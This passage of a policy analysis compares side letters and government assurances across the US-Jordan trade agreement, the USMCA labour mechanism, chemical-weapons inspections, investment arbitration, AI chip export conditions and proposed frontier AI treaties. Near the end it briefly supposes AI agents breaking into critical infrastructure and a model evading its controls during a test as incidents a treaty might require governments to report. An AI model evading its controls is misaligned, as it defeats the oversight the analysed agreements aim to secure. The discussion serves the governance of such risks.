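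Other results are weaker. The American Economic Liberties Project found that most cases since 2023 had not produced a new union or collective agreement, and that training sessions and company promises of neutrality often had no lasting effect. An auto-parts plant in Piedras Negras closed in October 2023, about six months after the two governments agreed on a plan for it, though the Labor Department's list does not establish why. El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026) reports that handling times had tripled as complaints reached a record.

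The same newspaper's figure of four completed repair plans in 52 cases probably makes the results look worse than they are, because many cases end without a formal plan. ICPA quotes USTR as counting only 14 such plans by October 2026. Mexico's labour ministry answered that it had closed 33 of the 52 cases, according to La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026). However, a closed case does not necessarily mean the problem was fixed, and half of the first 32 cases ended during Mexico's own review.

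### Why governments used it

| | Jordan agreement | CAFTA, as used against Guatemala | Rapid Response Labor Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A government | A government | One workplace |
| What the complaint must show | A recurring failure to enforce labour law that affects trade | The same | Denial of union rights at a workplace linked to trade |
| Main time limit | 150 days of talks before a panel | 60 days before formal dispute settlement | 45 days for the other government's review |
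| Penalty | An "appropriate and commensurate" measure | A capped fine, then trade sanctions | Tariffs or other penalties on the workplace's goods |
| Labour cases that reached a panel | None | One | Five or six |

A case against a single factory strains diplomatic relations less than a case against a government. The United States can accuse a tyre factory of dismissing union members without accusing the Mexican government of neglecting its labour laws in general, and any penalty falls on that factory's goods. A complaint under the Jordan agreement would have to be about the government's conduct.

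The trade test is also much simpler. A workplace qualifies if its goods or services cross the border or compete with those that do, so nobody has to prove a competitive advantage. The negotiators changed the USMCA's ordinary labour procedure as well. A panel now presumes that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade unless the accused government shows otherwise, and the agreement requires rules of evidence, which Claussen describes as a direct response to the Guatemala case.

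American law has narrowed officials' discretion over enforcement but has not removed it. Officials have to answer a petition by a deadline, but they still decide whether the evidence is credible. In the mechanism's first five years they received 56 petitions and opened 37 cases. Congress also funded the work, providing $180 million over four years to support Mexico's labour reforms and another $30 million over eight years for monitoring, which included labour attachés in Mexico.

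The United States also faces very little risk of a complaint in return. Mexico can challenge an American workplace only if it is already under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects union rights, and Mexico has never done so. Mexican lawyers quoted in El Economista's *México ha estado más veces en el banquillo de los acusados* (2026) call the arrangement unequal. A procedure that exposed both countries equally might have produced fewer cases.

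The best evidence that a clause's design matters comes from the USMCA. The same governments, with the same alliance and trade, can choose between two labour procedures, an ordinary dispute between governments and a faster mechanism. Neither has a known side letter. Claussen found that no public complaint had led to an ordinary labour dispute, while the faster mechanism has had about fifty cases. The comparison is imperfect, because a union that can use the faster procedure has less reason to ask for the slower one. But it suggests that a clause's procedure can greatly affect how much it is used, even when the politics stay the same.

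It also suggests that a letter could do more harm to a good procedure than to a poor one. If the United States and Mexico had exchanged letters like those of 2001 about the fast mechanism, and officials had taken them seriously, the letters could have discouraged dozens of cases, whereas in Jordan there may have been almost no cases to discourage.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

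In arms control, the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on challenge inspections has gone unused despite its strong procedure. Article IX of the convention, which entered into force in 1997, lets any member request a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory. The other government has no right to refuse, and the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

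No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 24 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no later request is publicly known. In the first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never asked for a challenge inspection there. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, a US-led coalition bombed several sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

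A government may have good reasons not to request an inspection. The request might reveal what its intelligence services know, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help to clear the accused. Article IX also offers less confrontational options. A member can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the members.

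Challenge inspections therefore help test the lessons of the USMCA. Governments may leave a procedure unused if invoking it would harm them politically, even when the accused government cannot block it. But the number of requests does not measure deterrence. The right to request an inspection may deter some violations because a government planning one cannot be sure that nobody will invoke it.

### What the comparison implies for Jordan

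A clause can go unused without a side letter. The letters may still have had an effect in Jordan, because a clause can go unused for several reasons at once.

The absence of a panel case against Jordan is, by itself, only weak evidence that the letters ruled one out. By 2014 the United States had trade agreements with 20 countries, according to GAO. Leaving out the Rapid Response cases, it had taken one of the 19 countries other than Jordan to a panel over labour. As a rough estimate, if the letters had no effect, the chance of seeing no panel case against Jordan would still be 18 in 19, or about 95%. If an observer initially thought it equally likely that the letters ruled out a panel completely or had no effect, learning that there was no case should raise their confidence that the letters ruled one out from 50% to only about 51%.

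This may understate the evidence from the silence, because Jordan faced an unusually well-supported complaint and most of the 19 countries did not. Of the five complaints that the Labor Department accepted between 2008 and 2014, one led to a panel. At that rate, the observer's confidence would still rise only slightly, to about 56%, and five complaints are too few to give a reliable rate.

The small volume of trade, Jordan's value as an ally and the agreement's weak panel procedure would also have discouraged a complaint. Human Rights Watch points out that the agreement lacked the procedures for carrying out a panel's report that every other US trade agreement since NAFTA contained. Because these factors would have had the same effect as the letters, the Jordan case alone cannot show how much each contributed. Comparing the years before and after the letters would not help either, because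 the two governments exchanged them before the agreement came into force.

Similar agreements offer a limited comparison. The GAO audit that found no formal consultations with Jordan by 2009 also found none with Chile, Morocco or Singapore. Bahrain is a closer match because it is also a small Arab monarchy and a US ally. The Labor Department accepted a complaint about Bahrain, and in 2013 the United States formally requested consultations under the labour chapter of their agreement, but the case did not go to a panel. The United States never formally requested consultations with Jordan.

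That difference could indicate that the letters mattered, but it fits poorly with their wording, which favours consultations. The Labor Department was not responsible for complaints about Jordan, which is at least as good an explanation. A better test would need an ally with a similar panel procedure, an equally serious complaint and no letter, and Bahrain meets only some of these conditions.

USTR's internal files on the 2006 complaint would be more informative than further counts, especially if they show that Jordanian diplomats cited the letter in the talks. If the files cover only the alliance, the shortage of inspectors and the difficulty of forming a panel, the letter probably made little difference. The American Economic Liberties Project obtained its count of Rapid Response petitions through a freedom-of-information request. A similar request might obtain the Jordan files, although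 officials could withhold legal advice and diplomatic correspondence, which are the parts most likely to mention the letter.

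## How assurances from host governments differ

In the 2001 exchange, each government wrote as a possible complainant and said it would limit its own use of enforcement. Governments more often give assurances about activities on their own territory. The term "host-government assurance" has no fixed legal meaning, and an investor and an export-control official may well use it for different things. Here it means a promise that a government makes to a foreign state, a company or an international body about an activity on its territory.

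An assurance from a host government usually runs in the opposite direction from the Jordan letters. The host government is the party that others might complain about, and it typically promises to do something extra, such as guarding imported equipment, or to keep its rules stable for a company that is about to invest.

| | Letter like Jordan's | Promise to a foreign investor | Promise to a state that supplies AI chips |
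|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | A government that could bring a complaint | The host government | The host government |
| Who relies on it | The government that might face the complaint | The company | The supplying government |
| Effect on duties | The duties stay the same, but enforcement may shrink | The host takes on more, or gives up some freedom to change its rules | The host takes on more |
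| Who can act on a breach | The other government | The company itself | The supplying government |
| How | An objection before a panel, which would probably fail | Arbitration, usually for money | Refusing or withdrawing export licences |

### Promises to foreign investors

In an investment treaty, states promise to protect each other's investors. The usual protections include fair and equitable treatment and compensation for expropriation. Expropriation can be an outright seizure or a regulation that destroys an investment's value. Most of these treaties let an investor take the host government to arbitration without first persuading its home government to act.

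This makes a large difference to how often anyone brings a case, because an investor does not have to worry about an alliance and keeps any money it wins. According to *Dispute Settlement*, a chapter in a Commonwealth guide to investment treaties, investors had filed 450 known claims by the end of 2011. Of the 220 that had ended, tribunals decided about 154 (70%) and the parties settled the rest. Disputes between governments under trade agreements outside the WTO had produced far fewer decisions.

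A minister's letter to a company is not part of the treaty, but it can count in arbitration in two ways. A tribunal may find that the letter gave the company a legitimate expectation, meaning one it could reasonably hold when it invested, and that the government treated the company unfairly by failing to meet it. Some treaties also have an umbrella clause, which obliges the host to observe its commitments about investments, so breaking such a commitment can itself breach the treaty. The US model investment treaty of 1984 had an umbrella clause, but the 2004 model dropped it.

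*Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000) is the classic case of an investor relying on officials' assurances. Metalclad, an American company, bought a Mexican firm that held federal permits for a hazardous-waste landfill in the state of San Luis Potosí. Federal officials told Metalclad that it had the permissions it needed and that the municipality had no grounds to refuse a building permit. After Metalclad built the landfill, the municipality refused the permit, and the state governor later declared the area a nature reserve. The tribunal, under NAFTA's investment chapter, held that Metalclad had been entitled to rely on the federal officials' assurances. It found both unfair treatment and expropriation, and awarded Metalclad about $16.7 million.

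The case supports such assurances less strongly than that result suggests. In 2001 a court in British Columbia, where the arbitration had its legal seat, set aside the findings that depended on Mexico's lack of transparency about permits. It reduced the interest but let the rest of the award stand, because the tribunal had separately found that the governor's decree was an expropriation. That finding did not depend on the federal officials' statements.

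*Methanex v. United States* (2005) set out more precisely what kind of assurance an investor needs. California had banned MTBE, a petrol additive that was contaminating groundwater. Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of the additive's ingredients, claimed about $970 million. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory regulation, adopted for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had made a specific commitment to the investor not to regulate in that way. Methanex had no such commitment. The tribunal could have dismissed the case without stating this rule, because it also decided that it lacked jurisdiction, but lawyers have since cited the rule widely.

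In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the company challenged two tobacco rules under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. One allowed only a single variant of each cigarette brand, and the other required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of each pack. The tribunal held that a legitimate expectation must come from a specific undertaking or representation, and that general legislation does not create an expectation that the law will stay the same. Philip Morris could point to nothing more specific than general legislation. The tribunal also rejected its argument that Uruguay had made it a commitment by registering its trademarks. One of the three arbitrators dissented over the single-variant rule because he considered it arbitrary, not because he thought Uruguay had promised anything.

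An investor therefore has a much stronger case if it can show that a responsible official made it a specific promise before it committed its money. It can also show reliance more easily than Jordan could, because a company that builds a landfill after reading a permit has plainly changed its position. The test isn't entirely predictable, because tribunals need not follow earlier awards, and *Dispute Settlement* reports that they still disagree over basic treaty terms.

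Tribunals normally order only compensation, so a host government can break its promise and pay. The cost may still influence its decision. In 2012 a tribunal awarded an American oil company almost $1.9 billion against Ecuador, and the average case cost the two sides about $8 million in total. Critics of investment arbitration warn of regulatory chill, where a government avoids a useful regulation for fear of a claim. An assurance that rules will stay stable can then protect the investor at the public's expense, even if nobody starts a case.

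### Promises to a country that supplies AI chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced AI chips. One of its main concerns is diversion, in which chips approved for one country end up in another, such as China. Host governments can help prevent diversion by policing their ports, companies and data centres, so the United States has a practical reason to want their assurances.

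In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a partnership to build AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Their joint text, published in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), refers to protecting technology through "a set of joint commitments" and to "robust US security standards", but it does not list the commitments or identify the standards. The governments gave themselves 30 days to set up a working group to monitor progress.

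The public wording on Saudi Arabia is no more precise. In November 2025 the US and Saudi governments signed a memorandum on AI. According to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025), it gives Saudi Arabia access to American systems with an assurance that adversaries will not be able to use them. The White House phrase, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. and Saudi Arabia reach deal on nuclear energy cooperation*, is "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", which leaves unclear what each government has to do.

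#### What the published conditions require

The more definite conditions apply to companies. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still "engaging" with the companies about these requirements and would monitor compliance. No detailed version of the requirements appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach or whether either company has committed one.

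In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) gives as one reason the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". The rule itself, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also credits the UAE with a commitment to effective export controls. Neither document quotes the commitment or specifies what would break it.

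BIS did not rely on that commitment alone. Advanced chips sent to the UAE still need a licence unless everyone who will receive and use them is on an approved list. The list covers UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also includes eight American companies, among them Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. The Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or successfully applied to stay on the list. BIS considers other applicants' ability to comply and their past record.

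The change may have left G42 with fewer conditions. A shipment that needs no licence has no licence conditions, so the 2025 security and reporting requirements would not automatically apply to chips that G42 buys under the new rule. The working group might have agreed on replacements in private. General American restrictions on dangerous end uses and users still apply, according to the rule.

#### The draft that asked governments for assurances

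The Commerce Department came closest to a general requirement for government assurances in early 2026, when it drafted a rule on AI chip exports. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed American permission for virtually all such exports. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that clusters of 200,000 or more GB300s would have required security assurances between governments, and that the draft provided for possible on-site inspections. A buyer could not have met the assurance requirement alone, however good its own security was.

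The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, 2026). A White House official had already told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position on export controls (*Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, 2026). The Biden administration had published an earlier rule in January 2025 that also gave governments a role, but it never operated in practice. Under that rule, buyers without special approval in many countries could have obtained up to 50,000 advanced chips in total, or 100,000 if their government reached a formal agreement with Washington.

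The rule BIS did issue, in November 2026, mainly regulates companies. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the centre refuses to provide enough, BIS presumes the supplier knew of the prohibited use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

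This approach replaces a diplomatic promise with company records that an American official can ask to see. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions. A government could apparently face these measures without having promised anything.

#### How much power the supplier has

The United States can act on a broken promise far faster than the Jordan agreement's dispute procedure would have allowed. BIS issued the July rule without a public comment period, because export-control law exempts such rules from the usual requirements, and the rule took effect the day it was announced. BIS could presumably remove a company from the approved list in the same way, without needing a panel to find that the UAE had broken its promise.

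This power weakens as the chips arrive. If a country plans to buy 500,000 chips, the United States can still withhold 400,000 after the first 100,000 arrive, but only 50,000 after 450,000 arrive. In the formula for deterrence, the penalty *s* shrinks, though the chance of a response may stay high. The supplier recovers some of its influence as chips age and need replacing, unless the buyer can get good replacements elsewhere.

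The November rule tries to cover chips after delivery. A foreign data centre that later starts to provide the restricted computing power needs American authorisation for chips it already has, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but an American official cannot enter a building in Abu Dhabi without Emirati cooperation, and switching off a data centre there would be harder still. The host's promise therefore matters more after delivery, when the supplier's threat to withhold chips is weaker.

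The supplier may also be unwilling to use its power. BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by its military partnership with the United States and its support for an American operation called Epic Fury. The rule also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE has promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. These reasons would still hold if some chips went missing. Washington had similar reasons to avoid a quarrel with Jordan over the labour complaint of 2006.

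The United States has also given the UAE an assurance. After the working group met in March 2026, the State Department reaffirmed its commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). As in the 2001 letters, a government is indicating how it expects to use a power it holds, here the power to refuse licences. But this assurance is much more cautious, because the UAE has to show that it is complying, whereas Zoellick's expectation that the United States would not block trade did not depend on how Jordan treated its workers.

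### When a host government promises not to regulate

The contrast does not hold when a host government assures a company that the government will do less than a treaty requires. Suppose a country has agreed with other states to audit the developers of the most capable AI systems, and wants one of those developers to build a data centre on its territory. A minister writes to the developer that the government does not expect to carry out the audits. Like the letters of 2001, the minister's letter leaves the treaty duty in place, but the authority responsible for applying that duty says it will hold back.

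There is no publicly documented case of a government giving an AI developer such an assurance. A private letter would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no government has written one.

The hypothetical letter is in some ways worse than the Jordan exchange. Zoellick and Muasher represented the only two parties to their treaty, and each government gave its assurance to the other, which might have benefited from enforcement. In the hypothetical case, the other states would not have agreed to the letter and might not know about it. A promise to a company cannot release the host from its duty to those states. If the host skipped the audits, it would be in breach, and the letter would help prove the breach was deliberate.

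The host could also face a claim from the developer if the developer is foreign and protected by an investment treaty. If a later government decides to carry out the audits, the developer might argue that this breaks a specific commitment not to regulate, the exception that the *Methanex* tribunal described. The host would then risk a claim for compensation if it performed its treaty duty and a complaint from other states if it did not.

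The developer would not necessarily win. A tribunal might decide that no careful company could have relied on a minister's promise to ignore a published international duty, and the words "does not expect" are much weaker than a commitment. The developer would also have to prove a loss, and the cost of an audit might be small compared with the value of the data centre. But if the audit led the government to stop a model's release, the loss could be very large, and an official who knew this might prefer to skip the audit.

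In the closest documented parallel in AI regulation, BIS publicly announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Biden administration's chip rule, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. For about 18 months, the regulations contained binding controls that the agency had said it would not apply, including one on exports of the weights of highly capable AI models, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves.

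That announcement differs from the hypothetical letter because BIS made it publicly and to everyone. The rule was also purely domestic, so no treaty partner lost a promised benefit. But companies cannot always count on an agency to stay lenient or to keep interpreting a rule in their favor. In the November rule, BIS said that a separate, older control on chips had always been broader than some companies had assumed, and told those that had violated it to report themselves.

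## Whether such assurances could weaken frontier AI agreements

No publicly known side letter limits the enforcement of an AI agreement, and existing agreements contain little enforcement to limit. The United States and China have agreed to talk, but their published texts impose no duties. The Council of Europe's AI convention imposes duties but leaves disputes about them to negotiation. A letter like Jordan's could do more harm to the stricter agreements that researchers have proposed. Governments have not adopted any of these proposals, so the discussion of them below is based on other treaties rather than evidence from AI.

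### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the visit produced a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term SI.

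Neither text obliges a government to report anything. The two sides agreed to establish a channel, but they did not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify what a report should contain. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

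According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the US-China AI dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultation mechanism. They held a first session in September and promised another by the end of November. The two men who would discuss an AI incident are therefore also negotiating over tariffs. This gives each government something to bargain with, but also a reason to overlook an awkward incident when a trade deal is close.

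The two countries were still establishing the channel in November, Bessent said in a speech that Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It mentions neither the channel nor a new session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

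The most specific result came from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes at length, he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because a general could comply with it by approving a major operation and then leaving the choice of each target to software.

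VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. But the minister had written down his words, and Norway did not deny that he had said them. The public has only Bessent's two paraphrases of what was said in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account does not mention military decisions.

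A letter like Jordan's would therefore have no effect here, because the two governments have no binding clause or formal procedure to set aside. What they have given each other resembles a side assurance, although it accompanies no treaty.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all signed that day, but signing does not bind a state to carry out the convention. The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. A year after opening for signature, it still lacked the required ratifications.

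The convention binds the states that ratify it, but its duties are general. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research and development on systems not yet in use. Each party can choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or address the risks from companies by other means. The convention does not limit the training of AI systems or give anyone the right to inspect data centres.

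The follow-up procedure consists of reports and meetings. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, which can include the Conference. Under the convention, neither can force the other to appear before a panel or impose a penalty.

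If two governments promised each other in writing to prefer consultations, they would mostly be repeating the treaty. They could do more harm to the reporting duty, for instance by assuring each other that they would accept brief reports, but this would have limited effect because each report goes to all the parties, and any of them could ask for more.

### Two proposals with stricter duties

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it until developers can build it safely.

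Their main limit concerns the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

This limit is severe because it would prohibit new training runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025. By the paper's estimates, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would also prohibit some research, including work on algorithms that advances towards superintelligence.

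To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories produce them and monitor how data centres use them. Scher and colleagues list many ways of finding hidden chips, including mandatory reporting, power consumption records, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and challenge inspections. For enforcement they list export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of a forbidden project, but no court. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

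That council creates a risk that the Jordan treaty, with only two parties, did not have. If Washington and Beijing privately assured each other that they did not expect to use sanctions, all the other members would lose protection without their consent. They would have given up large training runs partly in return for limits on the two countries most able to break them.

The second proposal would permit more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty requiring strict oversight of training above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

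A pause order from an institute is not a dispute between governments, so a letter worded like Jordan's would not cover it. But a government may have considerable influence over its institute. If the government told a treaty partner that it did not expect the institute to order pauses, the institute's staff would probably notice, and they could easily be lenient because ordering a pause depends on judging whether a risk is "unacceptable".

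Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed earlier proposals, whose thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. Under one proposal, governments would review the threshold at an annual meeting in Geneva, and two researchers suggest a review every couple of months. Governments that had assured each other they would avoid confrontation could weaken such a treaty, without breaching it, by leaving the threshold unchanged.

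The same review describes a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. One group of researchers wants developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" before they continue. Another researcher, Righetti, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. He suggests designing tests strong enough to convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

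How much damage a side letter can do depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer may not train a model without approval, the safeguard operates before anyone complains, and reluctance to bring complaints matters only when someone ignores the rule. If training may continue until a government proves danger, the safeguard depends on a government being willing to bring a complaint. However, a strict requirement to prove safety before training could stop much harmless work, because evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, as the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged.

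### A letter like Jordan's, clause by clause

Suppose two governments, A and B, sign an agreement with three binding clauses. Each government must admit inspectors to a data centre within a week of a request, report a serious AI incident to the other within 72 hours, and prevent any training run on its territory from exceeding 10²⁴ operations. A government that alleges a breach can use a procedure copied from Article 17 of the Jordan agreement. The procedure ends in an "appropriate and commensurate measure", which here might be a ban on selling chips to the other country.

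The two governments then exchange letters that use the wording of the 2001 letters. All three duties stay in force and a formal complaint probably remains possible, as under the Jordan agreement, but officials might become less willing to bring one.

The deterrence formula, *d*(*qs* + *r*) > *g*, shows how this could affect each clause. As in the labour example, the penalty *s* is 60 and the letter cuts the chance of a formal case, *q*, from 0.4 to 0.1. The other numbers vary by clause and are all invented for illustration.

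| Breach by B | Gain (*g*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Informal cost (*r*) | Expected cost without the letter | Expected cost with it | Does it deter with the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing inspectors | 20 | 1 | 10 | 34 | 16 | No |
| Hiding an incident | 10 | 0.3 | 15 | 11.7 | 6.3 | No |
| Training above the limit, with inspectors admitted | 30 | 0.9 | 40 | 57.6 | 41.4 | Yes |
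| Training above the limit, with inspectors refused | 30 | 0.4 | 40 | 25.6 | 18.4 | No |

#### Inspection on request

A request for an inspection is not a dispute procedure, so A can still make one after the letters, and any inspection that B accepts still goes ahead. But if B refuses, A's legal response is the formal complaint, which it has told B it hopes to avoid. Although A is certain to detect a refusal, B's expected loss from refusing falls from 34 to 16, which is less than the gain of 20.

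A can still announce that it regards the refusal as evidence of a hidden training run, which may embarrass B in front of its allies. If this raised B's informal penalty from 10 to more than 14, B would no longer benefit from refusing. But A might hesitate to request an inspection at all, because an official could read the letters loosely and see the request as the kind of confrontation they discourage. Governments have not used challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even without any such letter, so it might not take much to discourage a request.

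#### The 72-hour report

Most of this clause would still work. Once B has told its laboratories what to report and appointed someone to receive the reports, it can forward them to A even without the threat of a complaint, and for some incidents it would want to. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times quotes him as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. In that case, a prompt report would serve B's own interest, so *g* would be negative and the clause would need no enforcement.

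B has more reason to hide an incident that never leaves the laboratory, such as a model that evades its controls during a test. A report could reveal how advanced the model is or create pressure to stop the project. The chance that A detects such an incident is only 0.3, and the letter lowers B's expected loss from hiding it from 11.7 to 6.3. To deter B, A would have to detect about 26% of hidden incidents without the letter and about 48% with it.

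The letter would also make it harder to settle what counts as an incident. If B thinks a contained escape attempt does not qualify and A disagrees, only a panel could decide between them. Without one, B would report only what meets its own definition. The agreement would come to resemble the current arrangement between Washington and Beijing, a channel for incidents that each side defines for itself.

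#### The training limit

The letters have less effect on the most important clause. B's informal losses from breaking the limit are high, at 40, because A could respond by resuming large training runs or leaving the agreement. With inspectors in B's data centres, B's expected loss is still 41.4 after the letters, well above the gain of 30.

If B refuses the inspectors, however, the chance of detection falls to 0.4 and the expected cost to 18.4, so B gains by breaking the limit. B would also gain without the letters, when the expected cost would be 25.6. In this example, the limit depends much more on detection than on the threat of a formal case. The letters weaken it indirectly, by reducing what B stands to lose by refusing inspectors.

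Technical monitoring could prevent much of this damage. A can track chip shipments and electricity use and study satellite images without B's permission and without filing a complaint. With the letters in place, A needs to detect about 65% of large training runs to deter B, compared with 47% without them. If outside monitoring detected 70%, the limit would hold even if B refused inspectors. But chip shipments and electricity use show only that B has the hardware and is running it. Finding out whether B is training a new model or letting customers use an old one may require access to the site.

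All these results depend on the gain being moderate. If B's leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, the gain could be far above 30, and no penalty in the table would deter them. They have no reason to cheat if they believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that building it would probably kill everyone. The letters make hardly any difference to a government that firmly holds either belief.

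### A 270-day procedure and a fast technology

The procedure copied from Article 17 could take 270 days, or about nine months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI task horizons double about every four months. A task horizon is the length of the tasks a system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. At that rate, horizons would double about 2.2 times in 270 days, growing to about 4.6 times their initial length. If systems could handle eight-hour tasks when a dispute began, they could handle tasks of about 37 hours by the end of the procedure.

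This calculation assumes that a trend will continue, and it may not. Progress could slow, and an agreement that limited training would itself slow it. But a remedy can still come too late. A large training run usually takes a few months, so B could finish the forbidden model before the panel published its findings on day 240.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A country that trained a model in secret during a nine-month dispute could gain more than that lead. Sanctions could make it harder to build the next model, but they would not take away the one it had already trained.

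The slowness of the formal procedure both supports and weakens the case against side letters. A promise to make "every effort" before starting a formal case further delays a procedure that is already too slow, but a letter does little harm by removing a remedy that would have come too late. The record of the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism suggests that letters would threaten fast procedures more. If an agreement let A suspend chip shipments ten days after B refused an inspection, a letter in which A said that it did not expect to do so would remove a remedy that could have worked.

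### Consultation, withdrawal and the price of a signature

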